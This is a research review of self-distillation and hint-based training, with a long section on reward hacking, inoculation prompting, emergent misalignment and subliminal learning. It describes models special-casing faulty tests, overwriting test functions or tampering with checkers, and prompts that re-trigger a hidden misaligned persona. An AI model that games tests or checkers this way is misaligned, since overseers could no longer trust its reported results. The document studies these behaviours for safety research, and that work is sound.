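SDFT, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), gives the teacher a demonstration of how to do the task and trains the student on its own attempts. Robert and Qader report that SDFT causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, because the student learns from its own version of the answer and so changes less. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SDFT with other methods on eight benchmarks, and its gains were modest. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 39.1% to 41.8%, while ordinary distillation from Qwen3-8B raised it to 43.9%.

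### Storing a document in the model

A document contains facts that no student could work out from the question alone. But unlike the solution to a training problem, a document can be just as relevant after training as before.

In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) had a model write questions and answers about a set of documents. A teacher with the relevant document in its prompt then supplied token probabilities for each answer, and the student learnt to match them from the question alone. The documents came from four sources, with about 200 from each, and there were about 30 training questions for every test question. The table shows the percentage of test questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly for two of the sources.

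| Method | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no documents | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the written answers | 78.2 | 71.5 |
| Distilled from the teacher's probabilities | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| Untrained, with a search of the documents | 87.1 | 81.3 |

The distilled student kept 94% to 98% of the benefit of searching the documents. But the same training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a general test of six academic subjects from 38.3% to 34.0%. When ordinary instructions were mixed into the training, the score fell only to 37.2%.

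Kujanpää and colleagues describe the training as minimising the mutual information between the document and the answer. That cannot be quite right, because changing the student does not affect this quantity. The loss can fall because a question about a particular review always comes with the same review, so the student can memorise the facts and approach the teacher's probabilities. This memorisation can be useful because users may well ask about the same documents again, but memorising the solutions to training problems would not help the student solve new ones.

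Standard context distillation worked less well in *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which stored each document in its own adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to Qwen3.5-4B for questions about that document. On two sets of questions that draw on several passages, the model scored 7.0 without the documents and 46.7 with them in view, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. With adapters trained by standard distillation it scored 23.4, so it kept only 41% of the benefit of having the documents. RoDeL then used reinforcement learning to train both the model that writes the training answers and the student that uses the adapters, which raised the score to 44.2. On eight other datasets, the untrained model scored 42.5 with the document in view, standard distillation scored 30.1, and RoDeL scored 47.2.

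Much of that improvement may have come from learning to finish answers within the limit of 1,024 tokens, which included the reasoning. During reinforcement learning, invalid answers, meaning those that were empty or ran over the limit, earned −2, and all others earned between 0 and 1. The student's average reward started at about −0.86, so at least 43% of its answers were invalid. It ended at about +0.40, so at most 20% were. The student may therefore have absorbed more from standard distillation than its score suggests. The untrained model did slightly worse on one trivia dataset with the document than without it, perhaps because its answers also ran over the limit.

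A model with such adapters no longer needs the document in its prompt, but the developer still has to find the right adapter for each question. For questions about research papers, a search found the right adapter 32% of the time, and RoDeL's score fell from 41.3 to 24.1.

### Recalling a safety policy

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 to make models follow written safety rules without having the rules in the prompt. The model first reasons about requests and answers them with the relevant policy in its prompt. A second model, also given the policy, helps select the good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so it has to recall the rules. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has access to the policy.

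Deleting a policy from the prompt and keeping the answer written with it has the same form as deleting a hint and keeping the guided answer, which did so much damage in mathematics. But the policy stays the same from one request to the next, unlike a reference solution, which applies to a single problem. When a student writes "the reference solution says" about a new problem, it has to invent the solution's contents, which is leakage. It can be right when it writes "the policy forbids this", because the policy it trained on still applies, and the training is meant to teach it to cite that policy without seeing it.

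The safety case depends partly on how accurately the model recalls the policy, and counting correct refusals does not measure that. A model can refuse the right request while misquoting the rule, or quote a real rule but miss an exception. A direct test would compare the rules in the model's reasoning with the written policy and count the relevant rules it left out.

The experiments on stored documents give a rough idea of what such a test might find. Qwen2.5-14B got about a fifth of the questions on Reddit posts wrong, even after training on about 30 questions for each test question. Rules that few training requests call for would get less practice than that. But a safety policy is usually much shorter than 200 documents, and reasoning about it at length may help the model recall it.

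The experiment with numbered tasks suggests another risk. A model that encounters a rule only in requests about medicines could learn to react to any mention of medicines and ignore the rule's conditions. Snell and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by mixing the inputs, so it may help to train on requests that look alike but fall under different rules. Their experiment is also relevant to revising a policy. After retraining on the new numbers, the student performed the right task with 70% accuracy, compared with 81% for the teacher, which could read the instructions. A developer who keeps the policy in the prompt can change it by editing the text, without retraining.

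### Guidance about one problem

Qiu and Agarwal cite another 2026 analysis that attributes the failures of self-distillation in mathematics to this averaging over information specific to each problem. For x² − 11x + 24 = 0, the advice to look for two numbers with the right product and sum remains after the averaging, but the numbers 3 and 8 do not.

The text of a hint can differ from problem to problem and still affect the teacher in much the same way. *PreSO* (2026) compared full solutions with short hints that gave a key step or part of a derivation but not the answer. The hints shifted the teacher in a similar direction across problems, while full solutions shifted it in more varied directions. Training with hints raised the student's accuracy from roughly 14% to above 16%, while training with full solutions lowered it to between 2% and 3%.

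This fits the averaging account, although the solutions also differed from the hints in length and gave away the answer. A consistent shift is also not necessarily good. The teachers in the study by He and colleagues discouraged the word "wait" whatever the solution contained.

If the content of a particular solution mostly averages out, errors in it should matter little. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) found this on math problems with and without images, in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*. Their teacher models saw reasoning from a larger model, and it mostly made no difference whether that reasoning ended in the right answer. In supervised fine-tuning, where the student learns to write the reasoning itself, incorrect reasoning produced much weaker students.

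### Comparing hints about the same problem

Yu and colleagues compared four kinds of hint in one training method, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. GPT-5.4 wrote the hints for problems in science, mathematics and programming. For a quadratic equation, a step-wise hint with execution might be "find two numbers with product 24 and sum 11, which are 3 and 8", while one without execution would leave out "which are 3 and 8". The table shows accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese exam in many subjects, and LiveBench, a mixed set of recent questions.

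| Hint during training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5% | 36.7% |
| Steps with execution | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| Steps without execution | 71.3% | 49.8% |
| Summarised hints | 65.8% | 43.6% |
| None | 63.0% | 39.4% |

The untrained student scored 60.4% and 35.4%. Hints that gave the steps without executing them therefore produced a large gain, while hints that gave the final answer left the student slightly worse than before on C-Eval. Each figure is a single score with no confidence interval. Another run without hints in the same paper scored 63.6% and 38.3%, so differences of about a point mean little, but the best hint's lead is much larger.

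However, the run without hints is a weak baseline. DOPD shows the hint to both models while they score the student's answer, and uses the gap between their predictions to decide how strongly to train on each token. This calculation loses much of its purpose without a hint. Ordinary distillation, which has no such step, reached 65.2% and 40.9% without hints. Compared with that baseline, the gain on C-Eval is 6.1 points instead of 8.3.

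The good result in the table comes from combining this type of hint with a method that limits how much the student copies. When Yu and colleagues used ordinary distillation and gave the teacher moderate hints that contained no answers or execution, the student improved slightly at first and later got worse. They attribute this to the information gap between the two models.

Their experiment with images weakens the case against using final answers as hints. Students whose training used the answer scored 64.6% and 63.2% on two visual tests, compared with 63.2% and 60.0% for students whose training used no hint. The best hint, a box around the relevant object with its name, led to scores of 67.4% and 67.2%.

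A hint that improves the teacher does not always improve the student. *VC-OPD* (2026) compared hints that gave reasoning, answers, general image descriptions, or cues about what to look at for a particular question. The teacher's score with each hint did not determine how well the student did, and the student trained with the cues did better. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding detailed reasoning to a full solution moved the teacher further from the student but lowered the student's accuracy.

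### A critique that follows the student's own steps

A worked solution may do harm simply because it takes a different route from the student's. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) tested an alternative. A 32-billion-parameter critic reads the reference solution and the student's attempt, copies the student's correct steps word for word, replaces the first wrong step and continues from there. The teacher sees this critique instead of the reference solution.

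They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 problems and sampled 12 answers to each of 30 others.

| Training | Correct answers, of 360 | Problems where the most common answer was right, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71 | 8 |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 110 | 13 |
| Self-distillation with the critique | 129 | 17 |

The critique leads the reference solution by 5.3 percentage points, or 19 answers. With only 30 problems, a few of them could produce a gap that size. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure, which can inflate the scores in all three rows.

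The token scores suggest a plausible reason for the lead. In one example where the student's answer was correct, the teacher with the reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token because it assigned higher probability to the reference solution's wording, while the teacher with the critique raised probabilities throughout. In a faulty attempt, the teacher with the critique supported the steps before the error and sharply lowered probabilities after it.

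This depended on the critic repeating the correct steps. When it wrote only "This step is correct", the teacher again lowered probabilities across correct work. A language model tends to give high probability to text it can copy from its prompt, so repeating a correct step raises the probability the teacher gives that step. The critique of a wholly correct attempt is largely a copy of the attempt, so training on it works much like rewarding correct attempts. A reference solution does not give that signal. The critique's advantage may therefore come partly from the critic's judgement of which attempts and steps were correct.

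*SAPD* (2026), which used reference solutions rather than the student's own attempts for training, also found that matching the guidance to the current step helped. This worked better than showing the teacher the whole solution throughout, and better than shuffling the pieces so that each step had guidance meant for another step of the same problem.

### Does the reconstruction criterion predict these results?

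Robert and Qader rank kinds of guidance by risk, using their criterion of whether the student can reconstruct the guidance at deployment. Final answers are the riskiest, followed by worked solutions, full reasoning, plans, rubrics (lists of what a good answer should contain) and feedback on errors. They say the ranking is only partly supported.

This criterion fits the two extremes of the text comparison by Yu and colleagues, where the final answer did worst and steps without execution did best. It does not explain why summarised hints did worse than those steps, since a summary should be at least as easy to reconstruct. The criterion also concerns only a hint's risk, not its usefulness, and a hint can be safe because it tells the teacher very little. Rubrics seem to have this weakness, as Robert and Qader report that rubrics preserve variety in the student's answers but add little accuracy.

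Other results contradict the order. Kaur and colleagues found that final answers were less harmful than full solutions. Zhang and colleagues saw a larger gain from polished solutions than from central ideas, but that difference could be due to chance.

Critiques are doubtful evidence for the criterion. Robert and Qader class them as something the student can reconstruct, but a critique of a faulty attempt contains a corrected derivation. When an attempt was hopeless, the critic wrote a complete new solution, and the token scores then resembled those from a reference solution. So a critique can reveal as much as the reference does. It differs mainly in how closely it follows the student's text, which is not part of the criterion.

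Stored documents are a clearer exception to the criterion, which treats information the student has to memorise as harmful. No student can reconstruct the contents of a product review from a question about it, yet the students in the document experiments memorised such facts and used them correctly. Memorising a fact is useful if the model will still need it at deployment, and harmful if the fact belongs to a training problem that will not come up again.

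Researchers could test the criterion more easily if they measured, before training, how often the student model can write each hint when given only the problem. The same kind of hint could turn out to be safe for one student and harmful for another, which a single ranking of hint types cannot show.

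## Do behaviours prompted during data generation persist once the prompt is gone?

Prompted behaviours can persist even if the developer discards every answer that displays them. A prompt that encourages cheating changes how a model reasons as well as what it submits, and a student model trained on that reasoning without the prompt can become more inclined to cheat. Researchers have also used training prompts to reduce bad habits. If the training prompt openly asks for a bad habit, the student shows less of it under ordinary prompts, although the habit may return under prompts that resemble the training prompt.

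### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to teach reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, from data that contained none. They gave the student model, GPT-4o-mini, programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the only way to pass every test is to add a special case for that input.

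Azarbal and colleagues gave a model a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and 28% of its answers special-cased. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find honest ones, used another model to detect any remaining hacks, and then checked by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 honest answers. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the system prompt deleted and another with the prompt kept. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained without the prompt hacked significantly more often than before training, while the copy trained with it hacked less often.

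The programs were genuine solutions, but the reasoning before them was often about the tests. In half of the answers the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", then writes the correct function. That thought is a response to the system prompt, but because the prompt is deleted from the training data, the student learns to consider such workarounds unprompted. Filtering on the final program doesn't catch this, just as checking guided mathematics solutions for correctness didn't catch answers that were stated too early.

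Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. One reader of the post sensibly suggested that the examples teach a model both to think about the tests and to submit an honest program, so a model that already thinks about the tests has only the second left to learn.

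The post's most striking comparison is weaker than it sounds. Training on honest answers with the cheating prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks, but the ordinary run kept the prompt, which limits how far the behaviour spreads. Hacking rose the most when Azarbal and colleagues trained on the hacks with the prompt removed.

Filtering can also fail in reinforcement learning, even when no prompt changes. *Steering RL Training* describes programming problems on which Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that tested its code. With no countermeasure, the trained model hacked 79% of the time. When the researchers used a perfect detector to drop every hacked answer from the updates, the trained model still hacked 0.9% of the time, compared with almost never when they penalised hacks instead. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved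 the problem counted as correct, so they stayed in the training data, and overwriting became more common.

### Asking for the bad habit during training

A later method from Azarbal and other colleagues swaps the prompts round. In recontextualization, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Conditional misalignment*, a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. For instance, it might write programs after an instruction to solve the problem properly, then train on them with a prompt that allows special cases. The student learns to behave well even when its instructions would let it misbehave. (The 2025 post uses the same word for its own, harmful arrangement.)

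In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the training answers unchanged, including any bad habits, but adds a request for the bad habit to the training prompts and removes it at deployment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with short mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both traits from such data. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. The separation was imperfect, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn the capitals less well.

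Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the same thing with reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. One training instruction asked for programs that would pass the visible test but fail on anything else. Students trained with such instructions later wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than a student trained without them. With two of the four instructions, the student did better than the original model, although every program in its training data was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those programs.

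Inoculation can also limit emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may go on to give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation on three datasets that have this effect, one of which contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the students became far less misaligned in other conversations, though those trained on insecure code still wrote it.

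### Why asking for a trait can suppress it

Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for a behaviour in the training prompt makes answers that show it less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the raw score of the answer's next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose an answer begins with "Primero" (the numbers here are invented). Under an ordinary prompt, the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99. Under the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the probability is 0.9, so 1 − p is 0.1. The prompt does not mention the capitals in the training answers, so they stay surprising and the model learns them.

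The same reasoning applies to the other two arrangements. The more the answers differ from what the model would have written under the training prompt, the more training moves the model towards them.

| Method | Prompt when the answers were written | Prompt during training | Usual effect under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers with the cheating prompt deleted | Encourages cheating | Does not mention cheating | More cheating than if the prompt is kept |
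| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour |
| Inoculation prompting | Any | Requests the trait | The trait spreads less |

In the first row, the answers show more interest in tests than the bare prompt would produce, so training increases that interest. In the second, they show less misbehaviour than the permissive prompt would produce, so training reduces misbehaviour. Context distillation and deliberative alignment use the same mismatch between prompt and answers to instil behaviour the developer wants.

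If this account is right, a request should inoculate only if the model can already comply with it. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it later inoculated the model. The correlations between the two were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. The fifth case used a base model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. The instructions had no visible effect on it before training, yet some of them still inoculated it. Small changes of wording also mattered more than the account would suggest. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct protected it against sycophancy much better than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct.

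In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, wanting it to learn French but not the cipher. The original model could not write the cipher on request, and asking for it in the training prompt did not stop the model from learning it. They then trained an adapter to produce the cipher and attached it to the model while the model trained on the enciphered French. After they removed the adapter, the model could write French but did not reliably know the cipher, even though it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. This method did not use a prompt, so the essential condition seems to be that something temporary already accounts for the unwanted trait.

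### When an irrelevant prompt works too

A student can also learn to treat the training prompt as a cue, regardless of its content. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the student may learn the new behaviour mainly for prompts that begin that way, and the behaviour will then look suppressed in a test that omits the sentence.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, checked for this by training with irrelevant statements, such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise. In five of the seven setups they borrowed from the two original papers, at least some of these statements suppressed a trait, occasionally as well as a proper inoculation prompt did. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, the statements instead made both traits spread further.

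Varying the wording should weaken such a cue, so Riché and Warncke also trained with thousands of rephrased inoculation prompts. This usually restored the traits they wanted to keep, which a single fixed prompt had often suppressed along with the unwanted ones. But it often brought back the unwanted traits too, and in the insecure-code experiment it entirely removed the protection against emergent misalignment. It is unclear how much of the original benefit came from the fixed wording, because rephrasing may also interfere with genuine inoculation. Most of their data points come from a single training run.

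The content of the prompt matters. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions to hack worked much better than instructions unrelated to hacking. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but left out the bad behaviour, and it gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that prompts requesting the trait did better than placebos.

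### Does the trait stay tied to the prompt?

One objection to inoculation is that the student still learns the bad behaviour and will show it when something in a prompt resembles the training request. Tests from 2026 largely support this objection.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Some of that increase may come from the models simply following the prompt, since it is an instruction to be malicious.

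Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same inoculation prompt, then tested it with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The resulting model gave misaligned answers, while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not. Obedience can't explain this result, because the test prompts didn't ask for misaligned answers.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained students on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When asked their name in that format, students trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Other students were inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine runs out of ten this suppressed the persona when there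 was no system prompt, but when given the inoculation prompt, the students claimed to be Hitler almost every time, far more often than those trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" revived the persona up to 90% of the time in some students and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could revive it. After inoculation with a differently worded prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so these results do not show how easy it is to trigger inoculated models in general.

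A student seems to react to prompts that put it in an internal state similar to the one it was in during training, even if the wording differs. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it answered under different prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, similarity to the activations in inoculated training had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt revived misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the text. For capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. These correlations don't establish that the internal state causes the relapse, but comparing activations could still help a developer choose which prompts to test, since guessing from the wording would miss many triggers.

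### Weakening the tie

If surprise drives learning, a student should link the behaviour less strongly to the inoculation prompt when it trains on answers it wrote itself under that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with trivia questions and deliberately wrong answers. When they repeated the inoculation prompt at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers in the self-trained GPT-4.1. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across training sets, the less probable the answers were for the student, the more misaligned it became when triggered, as expected.

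Adding reasoning to the training answers also seemed to help. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after ordinary training on another model's answers and 3.1% when the training answers included that model's reasoning. The reasoning often includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, which may act as a longer inoculation. But the rate was 6.3% when the other model reasoned and Dubiński and colleagues then deleted the reasoning, so about four fifths of the improvement came without training on the reasoning text.

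Another approach is to train the student on examples of how to behave when the prompt does not request the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of training examples that lacked the unwanted trait, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Averaged over six pairs of traits, the students showed less of the unwanted trait under prompts that did not request it, and more of the wanted one, than after standard inoculation. A control that used the same examples equally often, but with the inoculation prompt on all of them, did less well. The two runs differed only in the prompts on the clean examples, so this is unusually direct evidence that students learn which behaviour belongs to which prompt. The students would still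 show the unwanted trait when explicitly asked to.

A developer can also make the trigger hard to reproduce. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English request with an invented token that they removed at deployment, so users could not type it. This worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour in inputs that users cannot reach rather than deleting it. Ordinary words can sometimes trigger the behaviour even when training used an invented token. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the misalignment score of a model trained with a token for "quarantine" rose from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 when prompts mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation. English synonyms for the token often worked as triggers too.

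Adapters avoid the problem of similar wording because the student never sees a request. The simplest version that Riché and colleagues tested left fewer and much weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. Versions that kept more of the wanted behaviour also left more triggers.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training of Claude, according to a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Dubiński and colleagues discuss. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. The model wrote its answers and trained on them under the same prompt, and it reasoned before answering. Both conditions weakened the triggers in the smaller experiments with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the inoculation prompt to finished answers and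 used supervised fine-tuning, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tasks.

The evaluations behind the 75–90% figure did not include the inoculation prompt, so the objection about triggers remains unanswered. To answer it, a developer would need to test the finished model with that prompt and with others that produce a similar internal state.

Results from smaller models vary. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses a puzzle environment where a model can pass by tampering with the checker, reports that two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt present and almost never once it was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave only modest protection, with some loss of programming ability and large differences between runs. A prompt asking for hacks can also lead the student to explore more of them, as Riché and colleagues point out, so it may practise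 cheating instead of solving the problem.

Developers may still want inoculation prompting as a second line of defence. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a post on an Anthropic project, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) recommend methods like it to limit the harm from hacks that other checks miss, though they do not test it there.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, also begins with a prompt that the developer later deletes. A teacher model with a system prompt such as "You love cats" continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to cats. They then train a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers without the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student trains on 10,000 examples and then answers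 50 questions about its preferences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student's reply when asked about its favourite animal, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

A reader could find and remove the discussion of test cases in the honest programming answers, but a list of numbers contains no visible sign of the teacher's fondness for cats. Filtering by content therefore offers no protection against subliminal learning. The system prompt still slightly affects which numbers the teacher chooses. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Blank and colleagues, who found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the data. This resembles learning from answers whose prompt has been removed, except that the visible content plays no part. Tan and colleagues found early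 signs that inoculation also reduces this kind of transmission.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to fine-tuning with adapters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that it needs neither adapters nor a shared starting point, and that it can occur between models with different architectures and training data.

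That last finding matters for the reward-hacking experiment. Azarbal and colleagues argued that their effect could not be purely subliminal because it also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the answers. If subliminal learning can cross between models, this argument is weaker than it was in 2025. The more obvious explanation is still that the answers often discuss test cases. Training the same models on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would be a better test, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be informative.

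## How can training data and training signals be built to avoid dependence?

The safest training answer is one that the student could have written from the problem alone. Developers can get closer to this by preparing the answers differently, limiting what an informed teacher reveals, or changing how the teacher's scores affect the student. The evidence is clearest for the first approach. Reported gains from the third are usually about two points, often on a single model.

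### Solving the problem again without the hint

A developer who knows the roots of x² − 11x + 24 = 0 can use them to check a model's answers instead of showing the model the roots. The model attempts the equation several times without a hint, and the developer keeps the correct attempts for training, so no step in them can depend on a hint. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a student model trained on such answers scored 16 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained on guided answers.

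The drawback is that hard problems take a lot of compute. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one correct answer, which is two attempts when p is 0.5 but 1,000 when p is 0.001. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the harder problem takes ten million tokens to produce one training example. The problems that needed a hint are the ones with a small p, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute will end up with training examples mostly from easy problems.

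One way around this is to train briefly with hints, then have the improved student solve the problems again without them. If the hinted stage raises the unguided success rate p from 0.001 to 0.05, each correct answer takes 20 attempts on average instead of 1,000. This only works if the hinted stage improves unguided performance, as it did in SAGE. Another way is to use hints that contain no results, like the search plans in *Search-RSI*, so the writer still has to derive the results in its written answer.

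### Discarding answers that lean on the hint

A text search for phrases such as "by the hint" or "the reference solution" takes almost no compute and removes the answers that most obviously rely on the hint. It will miss a factorisation that appears without explanation. A second model has to catch that by reading each answer and judging whether every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps.

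The audit by Qiu and Agarwal suggests how much such a reader would throw out. On hard problems that the model had never solved alone, they judged only 45.7% of the answers it got right with the supplied solution to be self-contained. In a similar audit on problems from OpenThoughts, the figure was 87.5%, and only 10% of the improved answers closely reproduced the supplied solution. A strict filter would therefore discard about one in eight of the OpenThoughts answers and more than half of the answers to the hard problems, where the developer has the fewest alternatives.

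Editing a response can be less wasteful than discarding it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, deleting the one line that gave the answer away recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy. The remaining loss may come from steps that no longer mention the answer but still lead directly to it.

A filter has to check the reasoning as well as the result, because Azarbal and colleagues' student model learned to cheat even though none of the programs it was trained on cheated.

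### Scoring an answer under the bare prompt

A developer can also look for dependence by measuring each answer's hint reliance, which is how much its log-probability drops when the hint is removed. This takes two passes over existing text, one with the hint and one without, and doesn't require generating anything new.

Averaging the drop in token probability when the hint is removed over a whole answer can hide dependence, because a single token may account for it. In "The left side is (x − 3)(x − 8)", the "3" may be very improbable without the hint, but the "8" that follows is much easier to predict because the product has to be 24. A developer should therefore look for the largest drop in any short passage. An answer that first tries 4 and 6, finds that their sum is 10, and then moves to 3 and 8 would show no such large drop.

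The score does not separate leaked results from techniques that are new to the student, because both look improbable under the bare prompt. Since the developer wants the student to learn new techniques, the score is better suited to flagging passages for review than to rejecting answers automatically. Xia and colleagues obtained gains by penalising reliance, but this is only indirect support, since they used the penalty to choose hints for reinforcement learning and not to select finished answers.

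### Mixing prompts with and without hints

If some training prompts contain a hint and others do not, the student can learn to use a hint when there is one and to search when there isn't. In Nath and colleagues' experiments, leaving some problems without hints improved results by ten points.

For supervised training, a developer could include the same equation twice, once with the hint and the guided answer, and once without the hint and with an answer the model found on its own. The closest evidence comes from work on inoculation by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who mixed in clean examples under ordinary prompts.

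Mixing guided and unguided examples can fail if the guided ones are mostly harder problems. Unguided answers are easiest to collect for easy problems, so a careless mixture pairs easy problems with answers that search for a solution and hard problems with answers that confidently assert one. The student could then learn to use difficulty as the cue, and assert answers to hard problems at deployment, where it has no hints. Some of the unguided examples therefore need to be hard problems, even though these take more work to collect.

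Developers have applied the same idea to informed scoring. Heakl and colleagues describe HDPO, which uses an informed teacher only on problems where every rollout failed. *DemoPSD* describes another method, SRPO, which sends each rollout to GRPO or self-distillation depending on whether it was correct.

### Teachers that hold back

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) proposed LEAP, an early remedy for language models that act step by step. The student attempts a task such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. When it fails, a teacher that knows where everything is rewrites the student's reasoning and action at the steps that need correcting. The student fine-tunes on the rewritten steps and tries again.

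They prove a lower bound on how well the best student from this process performs:

student's performance ≥ teacher's performance − H × (ε + γ).

Both performances are per-step averages. The term ε measures how much the teacher's actions differ from those of the best policy that sees only the student's history. H reflects how much recovering from a mistake reduces performance, and γ is an error that shrinks with more rounds of training. Giving the teacher more freedom to use hidden information improves its performance but also raises ε, so the best teacher uses only some of that information.

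Choudhury and Sodhi approximate this limit with a prompt that tells the teacher to use the hidden information without revealing it. For example, a student might be opening drawers to find a phone that is on desk 1. A teacher that writes "the phone is on desk 1" teaches the student nothing it can use elsewhere. The LEAP teacher writes that phones are often on desks, so desks are worth searching before drawers. That advice still holds when averaged over all the places the phone might have been.

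One experiment tested the trade-off with five versions of the teacher's prompt, each encouraging more use of the hidden information than the one before. Before training on the teacher's corrections, the student succeeded in 65.7% of 134 unfamiliar games. After one round of training, it succeeded in 73.1% with the prompt that encouraged the least use of the hidden information, 91% with the middle prompt and 5.2% with the prompt that encouraged the most.

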